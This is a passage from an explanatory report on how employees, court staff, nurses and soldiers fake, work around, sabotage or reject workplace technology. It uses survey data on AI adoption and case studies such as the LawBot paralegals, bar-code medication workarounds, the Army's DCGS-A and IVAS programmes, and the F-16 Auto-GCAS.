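An earlier survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com found that one in six workers sometimes pretended to use AI, HR Dive reported. That is slightly more than the later survey's 13 per cent, but the two companies surveyed different people and asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show a decline. WalkMe, which sells software meant to help staff use other software, did track a change over time, but it asked about pretending to know about AI, not pretending to use it. The share of US workers who admitted doing this in a meeting fell from 45.2 per cent in 2025 to 28.3 per cent in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, adds that 32.5 per cent had passed off AI-generated work as their own.

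Some workers fake AI use, while others hide it or cut back on it, as freelancers on Upwork did when they were observed. Overcounts and undercounts could cancel out in a company's total, making it look right even if the figures for nearly every worker were wrong.

### Risk scores that nobody reads

Police departments and courts had a form of this problem well before chatbots. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court that had both adopted predictive tools. Staff at both resented the tools, partly because they feared losing their skills and partly because the data let managers watch them more closely. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. In such an institution, staff can complete every risk form while decision-makers carry on as before.

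For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing instrument that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this. Counties already had their own habits for requesting background reports on defendants, the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of public opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it.

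Without deceiving anyone, a clerk can fill in the form correctly and a judge can openly leave it unread, and the court's records will still show a risk assessment in every file. The Virginia risk score, by contrast, did affect sentences, but a count of completed forms would have looked the same in both states.

### Paralegals and LawBot

Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University has studied why people use AI superficially. "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," he told the Washington Post. With Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, he interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* reports that staff who had to use AI felt it had taken the meaning out of their work, which made them less motivated to learn. According to the Post, the researchers found that a mandate may raise productivity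 at first, but that employees later feel devalued and look for ways to appear compliant.

The team also spent nearly two years watching two divisions of the law firm. The divisions did similar work for similar pay and had the same AI tool, which the researchers call LawBot. One manager told paralegals that it would help them draft documents faster. They used it for their existing tasks and felt like cogs in a machine. The other manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. Paralegals in that division used LawBot 58 per cent more.

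The manager's pitch may not explain the whole difference. The second division also got formal training, weekly lunches to swap tips, mentoring and time set aside to experiment, and with only two divisions, the managers' personalities could matter as much as anything they offered. The 58 per cent is also a usage figure, so it could include pretended use. Better evidence of genuine use is that these paralegals began using LawBot for legal research and case analysis and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to raise their numbers.

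Other divisions of the firm copied the pitch but still judged paralegals mostly by how many cases they handled. Karunakaran told Canadian HR Reporter (*Want staff to embrace AI at work?*, 2026) that use rose there and then fell. The decline was likely because a paralegal who spends an afternoon on case analysis handles fewer cases and so does worse on the main measure.

Usage targets can also lead workers to rely on AI too much. Karunakaran found that workers trying to hit targets such as token counts sometimes failed to check what the AI had written, and passed on briefs with errors that their colleagues then had to deal with. This unchecked output went into real legal work, whereas a repeated query at MedTech wasted a few seconds and harmed nobody else.

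## Workarounds, unapproved tools and sabotage

Some employees pad their query counts without changing how they do their real work. Others work around part of the required system or use an AI tool their employer has not approved. A few may try to make the official system fail. In 2026, surveys and headlines often called all of this sabotage, although the remedies have little in common. A hospital can replace a faulty scanner that staff work around, and a company can buy a better chatbot for employees who use unapproved ones, but neither purchase would stop someone who wants the system gone.

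### Bar codes on the cart

Much of the research on nurses' workarounds concerns bar-code medication administration, which doesn't need AI. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the codes on its packaging and on the patient's wristband. The two scans are meant to ensure the right patient, medication, dose, route and time.

In 2008, Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround to bar-code medication systems and traced them to 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached patients' identification codes to computer carts, and some scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them together. Early research on bar-code workarounds was mostly qualitative, so it gives better evidence of how errors could get through than of how many did.

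Scanning a patient's code from the cart defeats the identity check. The scanner still confirms that the drug suits the patient whose code the nurse scanned, but that may not be the patient in the bed. If she scans the wrong code from a row of them, the software reports a match and the wrong person gets the drug. Scanning in advance carries a similar risk, because two patients' tablets can get swapped before they reach the bedside. With either workaround, the record shows no sign of error, and after advance scanning it gives the time the nurse scanned the drug rather than the time the patient swallowed it.

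Workarounds often have mundane causes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, inflexible or badly maintained software, and interruptions from patients and colleagues. In *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, also from 2025, researchers saw nurses leave the computer in the corridor and memorise what each patient needed. Others worked from a printed list and signed the electronic record before or after giving the drugs.

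Distrust explains little of the use of these workarounds. When a scanner can read a code, the result is almost always correct. A nurse who memorises a drug list is saving time, and probably doesn't think her memory is more accurate. A workaround is therefore weak evidence that staff doubt a system, and managers who respond with accuracy figures may be addressing a concern that staff don't have.

Workarounds are also hard to count because people tend to follow procedure when someone is checking. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, so the nurses did not know what the observer was looking for. An observer may also need to know why a nurse skipped a step before classifying it as a workaround. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, counted an unchecked wristband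 as a workaround when the study reporting it named lack of time as the barrier. The review also describes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was. A hospital can notice a missing scan, but it has no way to count errors that staff have redefined in this way.

### Rejecting one AI and using another

People who avoid their employer's AI may still like AI. In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), a survey that included 800 US employees, 35 per cent paid out of their own pockets for AI tools at work because their employer did not provide the ones they wanted. More than a quarter spent at least $25 a month. People who spend their own money on these tools are hardly averse to algorithms, and any distrust they have is specific to the official tool.

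Workers may turn to unapproved tools because the official one is worse. Charles Radclyffe, who founded a software company, says in ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* that unapproved use often occurs "because the approved tools aren't very good". The official tool may also fit badly with the rest of the job. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of workers skip AI because using it interrupts their work and means moving data between systems by hand. Among workers who had abandoned approved tools, 30 per cent said the tool didn't understand their task and 29 per cent lacked the guidance to use it well.

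Another attraction of a personal account is that managers can't read its logs. The Upwork freelancers who relied less on AI when an evaluator was watching might well have preferred such an account.

Some workers have no official tool to reject. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, though only 40 per cent of the companies had official subscriptions. The first figure counts companies where at least some employees did this, so it does not measure how many employees did.

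Estimates of how many workers use unapproved AI vary with the question. WalkMe found that 45 per cent had done so in the past 30 days. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers do so every month, while an earlier article, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026), puts the share at two-thirds. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports two-thirds, but for office workers who secretly use banned tools, and a ban is a clearer rule than a lack of approval. About a third of workers in WalkMe's survey didn't know which AI tools their employer allowed, so some of them could not have said accurately whether they were breaking a rule.

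Employers also have mixed feelings about unapproved AI. In the same survey, 78 per cent of executives wanted to discipline staff for using it, yet 62 per cent thought the risk was overstated compared with the risk of using AI too little. Only 21 per cent of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy.

The main danger is to confidential data. Suppose a discharge planner in the invented hospital dislikes the official assistant and pastes a patient's notes into her own chatbot account. The notes go to a company that has no contract with the hospital and, depending on the account's settings, may store them or train future models on them. The hospital can't delete the notes and may never learn that they were shared, in which case it can't tell the patient.

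Workers often seem to enter confidential data into unapproved tools, though WalkMe's figure is ambiguous. WalkMe reports that 45 per cent of workers used unapproved tools, and adds that 36 per cent used them with confidential company, customer or employee data. If that means 36 per cent of all workers, four in five users of unapproved tools exposed such data. If it means 36 per cent of those users, the share of all workers is about 16 per cent. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which supports the higher figure, although Writer surveyed only people who already used AI.

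Evidence of actual leaks is more limited. In Writer's survey, 67 per cent of executives believed that an unapproved tool had already caused a leak or breach at their company, but this does not confirm that the incidents occurred.

Staff who use unapproved AI tools sideline the official system. But AI overall may have more influence than managers think, because their dashboard tracks only use of that system.

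### The 29 per cent

In April 2026, Writer, which sells AI agents to companies, reported that 29 per cent of employees in a survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Gen Z employees, born from the late 1990s onwards, the share was 44 per cent. The survey, conducted with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between December 2025 and January 2026, covered 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Press coverage accepted the term "sabotage" uncritically. State of Brand's *Companies Rolled Out AI With a Layoff Threat Attached* stressed that these employees were not merely "dragging their feet", but its list of what they had done included refusing to use required tools.

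Writer's announcement gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. None of these is sabotage in the strict sense, which requires an intention to harm the system. Employees who use public or unapproved tools are getting their work done with a different AI, and those who refuse to use AI may do so openly.

The announcement does not give a separate percentage for each act. Writer published those percentages for its previous survey, from December 2024, in which it counted 31 per cent of employees as saboteurs.

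| Act | Share of employees | Intended to make the AI fail or look worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved tool | 27% | No |
| Using AI tools the employer does not permit | 20% | No |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | Probably not |
| Refusing to use AI tools or their output | About 1 in 10 | No |
| Refusing AI training | About 1 in 10 | No |
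| Tampering with performance metrics so that AI seems to underperform | About 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Deliberately producing low-quality output | About 1 in 10 | Yes, if the aim is to discredit the AI |

The most common acts on the list are the least like sabotage. Failing to report a leak is a serious lapse, but if anything it makes the AI look better than it is.

That leaves only the last two rows as sabotage. Writer's wording doesn't make clear whether one worker in ten had committed each of the last four acts, or one in ten had committed at least one of them. In the first case, between 10 and 20 per cent of these employees were saboteurs, depending on how many had committed both acts of sabotage, and in the second, at most 10 per cent were.

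Even the row on low-quality output may overcount sabotage. Futurism describes the equivalent item in the 2026 survey as intentionally using poor AI output in one's work without fixing it. A tired employee who sends out a bad AI draft has done that, but she may not want to harm the AI's reputation. Careless use would be a better name for it, or overreliance if she didn't notice the errors.

It is also unclear how Writer arrived at the headline figure. The 2026 share is lower than the 35 per cent who had put proprietary information into public tools, so Writer can't have counted everyone who had committed any of the acts as a saboteur. Perhaps some of them answered a direct question and didn't regard themselves as saboteurs, or perhaps their employers allowed the tools. The follow-up question in the 2025 report asked employees for their main reasons for "working against" their company's generative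 AI strategy, which is much milder than sabotage. Someone who ignores a strategy she thinks is foolish could answer it honestly.

Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), the web page for the full results, uses stronger wording and describes the 29 per cent as "actively sabotaging" the strategy.

The two surveys also don't show a trend. With samples of 800 and 1,200, a fall from 31 to 29 per cent could easily be chance, and the first survey covered only the United States. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* reports a rise among Gen Z from 41 to 44 per cent. But the text of Writer's 2025 report gives the 41 per cent for Millennials and Gen Z together, while a caption on the same page gives it for Gen Z alone, so the two figures may cover different groups. Gen Z made up a fifth of the 2026 sample, or at most 480 people, so the margin of error is more than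 four points either way.

Both surveys also excluded anyone who did not use generative AI at work, including people who refuse it altogether. "Refusing to use AI" must therefore mean refusing particular tools or tasks.

### The 54 per cent

WalkMe's survey, published the same week, became the other main source for stories about an AI revolt. It covered 2,050 office and hybrid workers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), 54 per cent of workers had "bypassed AI tools" and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days. WalkMe calls this "outright rejection".

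That is a strong term, since a person has to do this only once a month to be counted. Someone who uses AI every day but writes one condolence letter herself is among the 54 per cent. According to the full report, it was a recurring pattern for about a third of the group, which would be roughly 18 per cent of all workers. The report also describes these workers as abandoning "enterprise tools", a phrase that would cover an expenses system as well as a chatbot.

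A further 33 per cent had not used AI at all. In Fortune, Lichtenberg added the two groups together under a headline saying that 80 per cent of white-collar workers "outright refuse adoption mandates". Neither figure is evidence that these workers were under a mandate. WalkMe itself says the non-users are "not resisting" and that nobody has reached them yet, which Lichtenberg mentions much further down in the article.

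The consultancy BCG (2026), however, reported in June that 74 per cent of frontline employees were using AI regularly, 23 percentage points more than a year earlier. The two surveys are compatible, since a regular user can still do some tasks by hand.

Writer sells a platform that it says gives staff autonomy and IT departments control, WalkMe sells software that guides people through other software, and BCG advises companies on change. A company that sells help with overcoming resistance has a reason to choose the most alarming name for it. That doesn't make the percentages false, and WalkMe's questions about why people gave up on a tool are fairly informative.

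### What the "saboteurs" say about their reasons

Writer asked the employees it had classed as saboteurs why they did it. The 2025 figures come from Writer's report, and the 2026 figures come from ITPro and Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*.

| Main reasons given | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting AI to take over their job | 28% | 30% |
| Security problems with AI | 28% | 28% |
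| AI diminishes their value or creativity | 33% | 26% |
| The company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% |
| AI adds to their workload | 24% | 20% |
| The company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% | Not reported |

Only 30 per cent of saboteurs, or about 9 per cent of everyone surveyed, cited fear for their jobs. That figure covers all ages, although Angelo's headline gives this fear as the reason Gen Z workers sabotage AI. People could choose several reasons and in 2025 chose two on average, so those who cited their jobs probably often complained about the tool or the strategy too.

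Fear for jobs was more prominent in the Software Finder survey, which asked about resistance in general. Lichtenberg reports that 45 per cent said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. Only 16 per cent of workers thought their company was adopting AI for genuine business value rather than because of hype or competitive pressure.

The fear has some basis. In Writer's 2026 survey, 69 per cent of executives said their company was making layoffs because of AI. Refusing to use AI is also risky, since 60 per cent of the executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use it. According to EMARKETER, only 27 per cent of employees thought they could lose their job for refusing. An employee who believes both threats has no safe choice, because using the AI well may help show that the company can do without her.

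### Few documented incidents

If one in ten office workers were deliberately making AI look bad, a company with 10,000 office workers would have about 1,000 saboteurs. Presumably some would be caught, and a few dismissals would end up in court or in the press, but hardly any such cases are publicly documented. Angelo and Lichtenberg report only survey answers and describe no incidents. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (September 2026) quoted Jamie MacLennan, an executive at the health-services company Telus Health, as saying that "a significant number of staff" were actively sabotaging AI strategies. He blamed employers for telling young staff that AI would take their jobs. The article gives no figure or example of the sabotage.

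In Brayne and Christin's fieldwork, police and court staff obscured data, which comes closer to an observed case of sabotage. But they also resented being watched, so even they may have been protecting their privacy rather than trying to make the tool fail. People also disable warning devices, usually to stop the noise.

Sabotage is hard to document because the person responsible hides it, and a deliberately bad instruction to a chatbot produces much the same output as a careless one. Employers who discover a case may also keep it quiet. The lack of documented incidents doesn't prove that sabotage is rare, but it is a reason to doubt that the self-reports describe anything very dramatic.

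### Resistance as bargaining over control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) cites factory studies from the 1950s to the 1980s in which workers sabotaged machines, collectively held back effort or developed their own technical procedures. Where employers controlled work through rules and paperwork instead of machinery, workers resisted through jokes, open criticism, workarounds and token compliance.

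Kellogg and colleagues interpret all this through labour process theory, which treats the workplace as "contested terrain". Employers try to get the most value from the labour they pay for, and workers resist to keep their autonomy and dignity. On this view, a new system is partly an instrument of control, however well it performs its official function. Employers can use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending what they do, to evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and to discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others.

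The invented hospital's alert can do several of these things at once. It recommends a bedside visit, records how long the nurse took to respond and lets her manager compare her with her colleagues. She might welcome the recommendation but resent the record. If so, a more accurate alert would not win her over, but an agreement not to use response times in her appraisal might. Kellogg and colleagues also count collective and legal action as resistance, so the nurses who rallied outside Kaiser's building were openly bargaining in this sense.

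The theory explains well the behavior of people who fear for their jobs or feel that AI diminishes their value. It may also explain why someone would pay for a private chatbot that her manager can't monitor. It is less useful for explaining the nurse whose scanner can't read a soaked wristband, since she would scan it if she could. And because the theory treats resistance as inevitable, almost any departure from the rules can seem to confirm it.

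An employer could learn which explanation applies by fixing the tool and seeing who still avoids it. WalkMe's respondents mostly complained that tools interrupted their work or didn't understand the task, so many of them might return. The bargaining theory would be more likely to explain the people who still avoided a tool that worked well, and the employer would have to ask what they expected it to do with the data or with their jobs.

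## Military systems that troops put aside

The US military comes closer than most employers to fixing a rejected tool and then checking who still avoids it. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) examines how major systems perform when troops use them in realistic exercises, and publishes many of the problems it finds. Its reports cover two Army systems that many soldiers disliked, an intelligence network and an augmented-reality headset. The Air Force had more success with software that takes control of a fighter jet from its pilot, although this might seem the most likely of the three to provoke distrust.

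### An intelligence network

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) gathers intelligence such as intercepted messages, drone video and informants' reports, and helps analysts find connections in it. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a version that drew on more than 700 sources and sorted the results into 12 types of record, such as people, vehicles and events. Software fused the records, merging duplicates and linking related ones, and an analyst could then draw a diagram of who knew whom in an insurgent group. Little of this was AI in today's sense, though a later version relies on machine learning, according to DOT&E (2022).

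A brigade field-tested the system at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2012) judged it ineffective, unsuitable and unable to survive a cyberattack. A server reboot or other failure interrupted key tasks every eight hours on average, and analysts often had to redo lost work. They also had to walk a lot between two areas, because the fusion software ran only in the top-secret area and most of the data was in the secret one. Coils of wire and guarded entrances separated the two. The testers had missed this problem in an earlier laboratory trial, where a single secured door connected the areas.

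After the Army removed the top-secret part, DOT&E concluded that the rest was at least as good as what soldiers already had, and the Pentagon approved full deployment in December 2012. An Army board also dropped the requirement that the system run for 160 hours between failures. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that basic training took 80 hours and that users considered a key workstation unreliable. GAO restricted its report, but The Washington Times (2013) obtained a copy.

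### The improved version

In May 2015 a brigade tested an improved DCGS-A for two weeks at Fort Bliss, Texas. Testers hid clues to ten enemy operations among terabytes of other intelligence. The analysts found the clues to all ten and located a bomb factory so quickly that the testers had the enemy set up a second and then a third. The brigade's commander said the system helped produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. DOT&E now judged DCGS-A effective, although the Army's test command had collected such poor data that only 61 of 113 planned measures could support a quantitative evaluation.

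Users still found the system hard to use. They gave it an average of 49 to 50 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which commercial developers consider 70 acceptable, and the scores did not rise during the test. These users were also unusually well prepared. Most had completed two rounds of training, which DOT&E equated to 18 to 24 months of training for an average unit.

They did not reject DCGS-A as a whole, but they put several parts of it aside.

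| Part of DCGS-A | What users did instead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for requesting drones and other sensors, which the Army had ordered the unit to use | Used a spreadsheet and a chat program | A request took over an hour with the tool and minutes without it |
| Tool for managing informants' reports | Asked to go back to simpler tools, and the testers agreed | Two failures had destroyed about 130 hours of work |
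| Enemy database, in some battalions | Tracked the battle with pencil and paper and updated the database afterwards | They could not update it and follow the fighting at once |
| Weather tool | Used an Air Force website | Its forecasts were wrong, because it could not read the Air Force's three-letter station codes |

Distrust explains the second and fourth rows well, because the analysts had seen those tools lose data or give false answers. In the other two rows, users may have trusted the tool but found it too slow. Making the sensor-request tool more accurate would not have persuaded anyone to stop using the spreadsheet.

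Opinions of the system also depended on who did the work and who benefited. The brigade's commander and staff were enthusiastic, but battalion staff, who were closer to the fighting, thought it helped them little. Battalion analysts entered data and sent it up to the brigade, where analysts changed it without telling them. The battalion analysts then spent hours looking for the changes.

Some of their frustration was avoidable. Battalion analysts complained that synchronising databases took hours, but a later laboratory test found that their method was by far the slowest of four, taking about two hours to do what another could do in under 20 minutes. They had chosen it because it let them send data when they were least busy, but scheduling a faster transfer a minute or two ahead would have given them the same freedom. Better training might have removed this complaint without any change to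 the software.

The unit also believed that DCGS-A sent the artillery inaccurate target locations. The few usable records suggested that a software fault was not the cause. Delay was a more likely cause, because about 30 minutes typically passed between the system receiving a report and sending out the target. An enemy vehicle can travel many kilometres in that time, so the gunners had good reason to doubt the location even if the software had processed it correctly.

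### Asking for Palantir

Many analysts wanted software from Palantir, a Silicon Valley company whose product finds and maps connections in large data sets. In 2010 Michael Flynn, the top military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, made an urgent request for an analytical platform. *Army leaders defend flawed intelligence* (2014) notes that the platform he described closely resembled Palantir's. The Army refused, saying that DCGS-A already did much of what he wanted and that improvements would supply the rest. Brill (2017), in *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement*, counts 28 urgent requests from the field over four years. In a memo quoted by The Washington Times (2012), the 82nd Airborne Division said that Palantir cut the time needed to solve hard analytical problems from several days to a few hours.

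Special operations units met similar refusals. Dilanian (2015) reports in *Is bureaucratic red tape hindering how special ops can do its job?* that six Army units about to deploy had asked for Palantir in the previous four months. Only two had received approval, both after members of Congress intervened. The Army said its policy was to grant every request, while special operations officials said they were considering each case.

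An intelligence officer in the 5th Special Forces Group explained in an email that the unit was using DCGS only because it came with laptops the unit badly needed. "We do not plan to use any of the DCGS apps or tools," the officer wrote. An inventory would have listed the unit as equipped with DCGS, much as a log-in count lists a programmer who never uses the assistant's answers. (The unit had a special operations version, which could do even less than the Army's.)

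Some regular units also appear to have left DCGS-A idle. Duncan Hunter, a California congressman and former Marine, told Brill that he had seen it switched off under people's desks in Afghanistan. The Washington Times (2012) reported that a Senate committee had noted that only 115 analysts there used the system's newer cloud tools. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many analysts could have used them.

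The Army's main defence was that Palantir could not replace DCGS-A. Harold Greene, a general in charge of acquisitions, estimated that Palantir performed 8 to 10 per cent of the required functions. Route Fifty's *Resistance to DCGS-A persists* (2015) reports that officials said it lacked functions such as electronic interception and the analysis of drone footage. The objection has some force, because an analyst who maps insurgent networks may need only one of the required functions, but the Army also has to equip specialists who work on intercepted signals.

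RAND's *Calling for a Time-Out in the Army Intelligence Software Debate* (2013) argued that Palantir and DCGS-A should not be compared directly, because Palantir competed with only some parts of DCGS-A. It also argued that analysts often chose between tools by taste, as people do between Macs and PCs. In its view, a well-liked interface could not justify changing an entire Army programme, but the Army might reasonably consider replacing some parts with Palantir. RAND disclosed that one of its trustees advised Palantir's chief executive.

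Palantir's narrow range gave the Army good reason not to replace DCGS-A everywhere, but less reason to refuse a unit that needed the few things Palantir did well. The Army also said that Palantir did not work with its other databases. If so, letting even one unit use Palantir would have been a problem, because other units could not have used that unit's intelligence. According to Brill, a draft evaluation by the government contractor MITRE found that Palantir did work with those databases, but the study was cancelled before MITRE produced a final report.

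Much of the press coverage relied on critics in Congress, especially Hunter, and on documents that helped their case. Palantir's lobbyists passed officers' emails on to congressional staff. Brill strongly favours Palantir and is a friend of the trial lawyer whose firm represented the company in a lawsuit against the Army. He concedes that Palantir's salespeople often prompted the requests from the field. Still, the soldiers' main complaints, that the system crashed and was hard to use, match what DOT&E and GAO found independently.

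The evidence that Palantir was better is weaker. An Army draft report from April 2012 found that 96 per cent of personnel using it called it effective and easy to use, but they came largely from units that had sought the software out, which would tend to raise the figure. Documents from the lawsuit show that officials ordered copies of the draft destroyed and issued a version without the praise. The Army denied trying to block Palantir, according to Inside Defense.

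A head-to-head trial could have settled much of this. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013) recommended that the Army compare DCGS-A with commercial products, but DOT&E and the Army had not agreed on what to test. According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019), the Army had soldiers try two vendors' products for part of the system in 2018. Based on the results, it chose Palantir, more than eight years after Flynn's request.

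### A headset that made soldiers ill

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that Microsoft developed for Army infantry. It projects navigation aids, tactical information and images from thermal and low-light sensors in front of the soldier's eyes, and it can show the view from a rifle's sight. IVAS is more a sensor and display system than an AI, but the Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it and closely studied how soldiers reacted to it.

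An infantry company tested the headset at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in mid-2022. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with the soldiers' existing equipment. The soldiers also shot on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment.

The company carried out its missions more successfully without IVAS. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, eyestrain, neck strain or disorientation. They also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe, and they preferred their existing night-vision goggles.

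Three missions are too few for a reliable comparison, and DOT&E's public summary does not give the size of the drop in targets hit. The soldiers presumably also had more practice with their old goggles. But they disliked the headset and also performed worse with it, so this was not algorithm aversion.

The Army had consulted soldiers about IVAS far more than most employers consult staff about software. Under an approach it called Soldier Centered Design, it surveyed troops after each major test and changed the headset in response. Yet the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had never set a minimum level of user acceptance. They could ask soldiers whether they would recommend IVAS, but had no threshold for failure. The audit, published shortly before the Fort Bragg test, warned that the Army could waste up to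 $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. Programme officials told the auditors that soldiers who didn't love IVAS wouldn't use it.

The Army's assistant secretary for acquisition objected that $21.88 billion was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign armies. He also argued against setting a threshold for soldiers' acceptance. He said that fatigue, weather and familiarity with older equipment all affect what soldiers say, and that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. In his view, soldiers' opinions should guide design trade-offs, but their acceptance should not be the key factor in deciding whether to start production.

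His examples are a fair warning against trusting first impressions, but they are all inventions that succeeded, so they don't show how often soldiers' dislike was justified. The inspector general answered that each programme could set its own acceptance level, so a rifle and a radio would not have to meet the same one. Army Futures Command, which oversees modernisation, had told the auditors that it inferred acceptance from "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS", a standard that IVAS also failed to meet at Fort Bragg.

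Even after the test, the Army planned to issue 5,000 headsets of the same version with better reliability and 5,000 of a slightly improved one. In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* reported that nearly 10,000 headsets would go into storage, apart from some that the Army might use for testing. GAO put the programme's cost at $1.8 billion, or about $180,000 per stored headset, including all development costs. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* quotes another GAO report citing an Army evaluation in which soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment.

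In *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, Task & Purpose reports that the Army said it had decided not to issue the headsets because of soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability. Soldiers' opinions prevailed, and few infantrymen ever had to choose between wearing the headset and disobeying an order, but the delay was expensive because the Army had already bought the headsets.

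This does not mean that soldiers reject augmented reality in general. The Army received more than 400 prototypes of a later version with better sensors and reliability. Soldiers have used some of them at the US–Mexico border, but the Army found them too expensive to produce in large numbers and has since started a successor programme. Anduril, a defence company developing a prototype for that programme, has also designed its own headset, with the battery in the soldier's chest plate to reduce strain on the neck.

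### Software that takes the controls

Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Often the pilot has lost track of which way is up or has passed out during a hard turn. Older systems sounded a warning, but pilots switched them off because of false warnings, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot.

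The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the aircraft out of danger. As Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, the system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and predicts whether it will hit the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back to the pilot.

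The designers of the collision-avoidance system required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid collisions, although that was the reason for building it. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that kept interrupting combat manoeuvres, even if it could have saved every aircraft.

Engineers ran flight tests in 1997, with Sweden's help, to find out what pilots would count as an interruption. Pilots flew towards the ground under various conditions and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that time mattered more than height above the ground, which earlier efforts had used to define a needless warning. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last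 moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

The engineers had to keep the combined errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path within 1.5 seconds, the time a jet flying at 250 metres per second takes to cover 375 metres. If the errors could have added up to two seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between a system that pulled up early enough to annoy pilots and one that sometimes pulled up too late.

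### What the pilots thought

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots said they trusted the system, Auto-GCAS, mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched what pilots learn in training. Two arrowheads on the cockpit display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground, so a pilot can see when the system is about to act.

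Niedober and colleagues measured more directly how much control pilots would hand over. On a ten-point scale of automation, 65 per cent of pilots were comfortable with level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports to the human what it did. Of the 15 engineers surveyed, 80 per cent chose the same level.

Test pilots are not typical users, though, because they had watched the system work many times and had some influence over it, whereas squadron pilots find it already installed. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports later interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Interviews can show why pilots trust or doubt the system, but pilots can also switch it off, and a record of how often they did so would be better evidence of reliance. Lyons and colleagues also worried about overreliance,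 since a pilot who expects the system to save him may fly more recklessly, perhaps using the arrowheads to judge how low he can go.

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in crashes of the kind it was designed to prevent. Published totals since then differ, probably because they date from different times. The research laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives the highest count, 15 aircraft, made up of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues give 98 per cent as the share of past accidents that the system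 was designed to prevent, so the figure isn't based on a count of saves.

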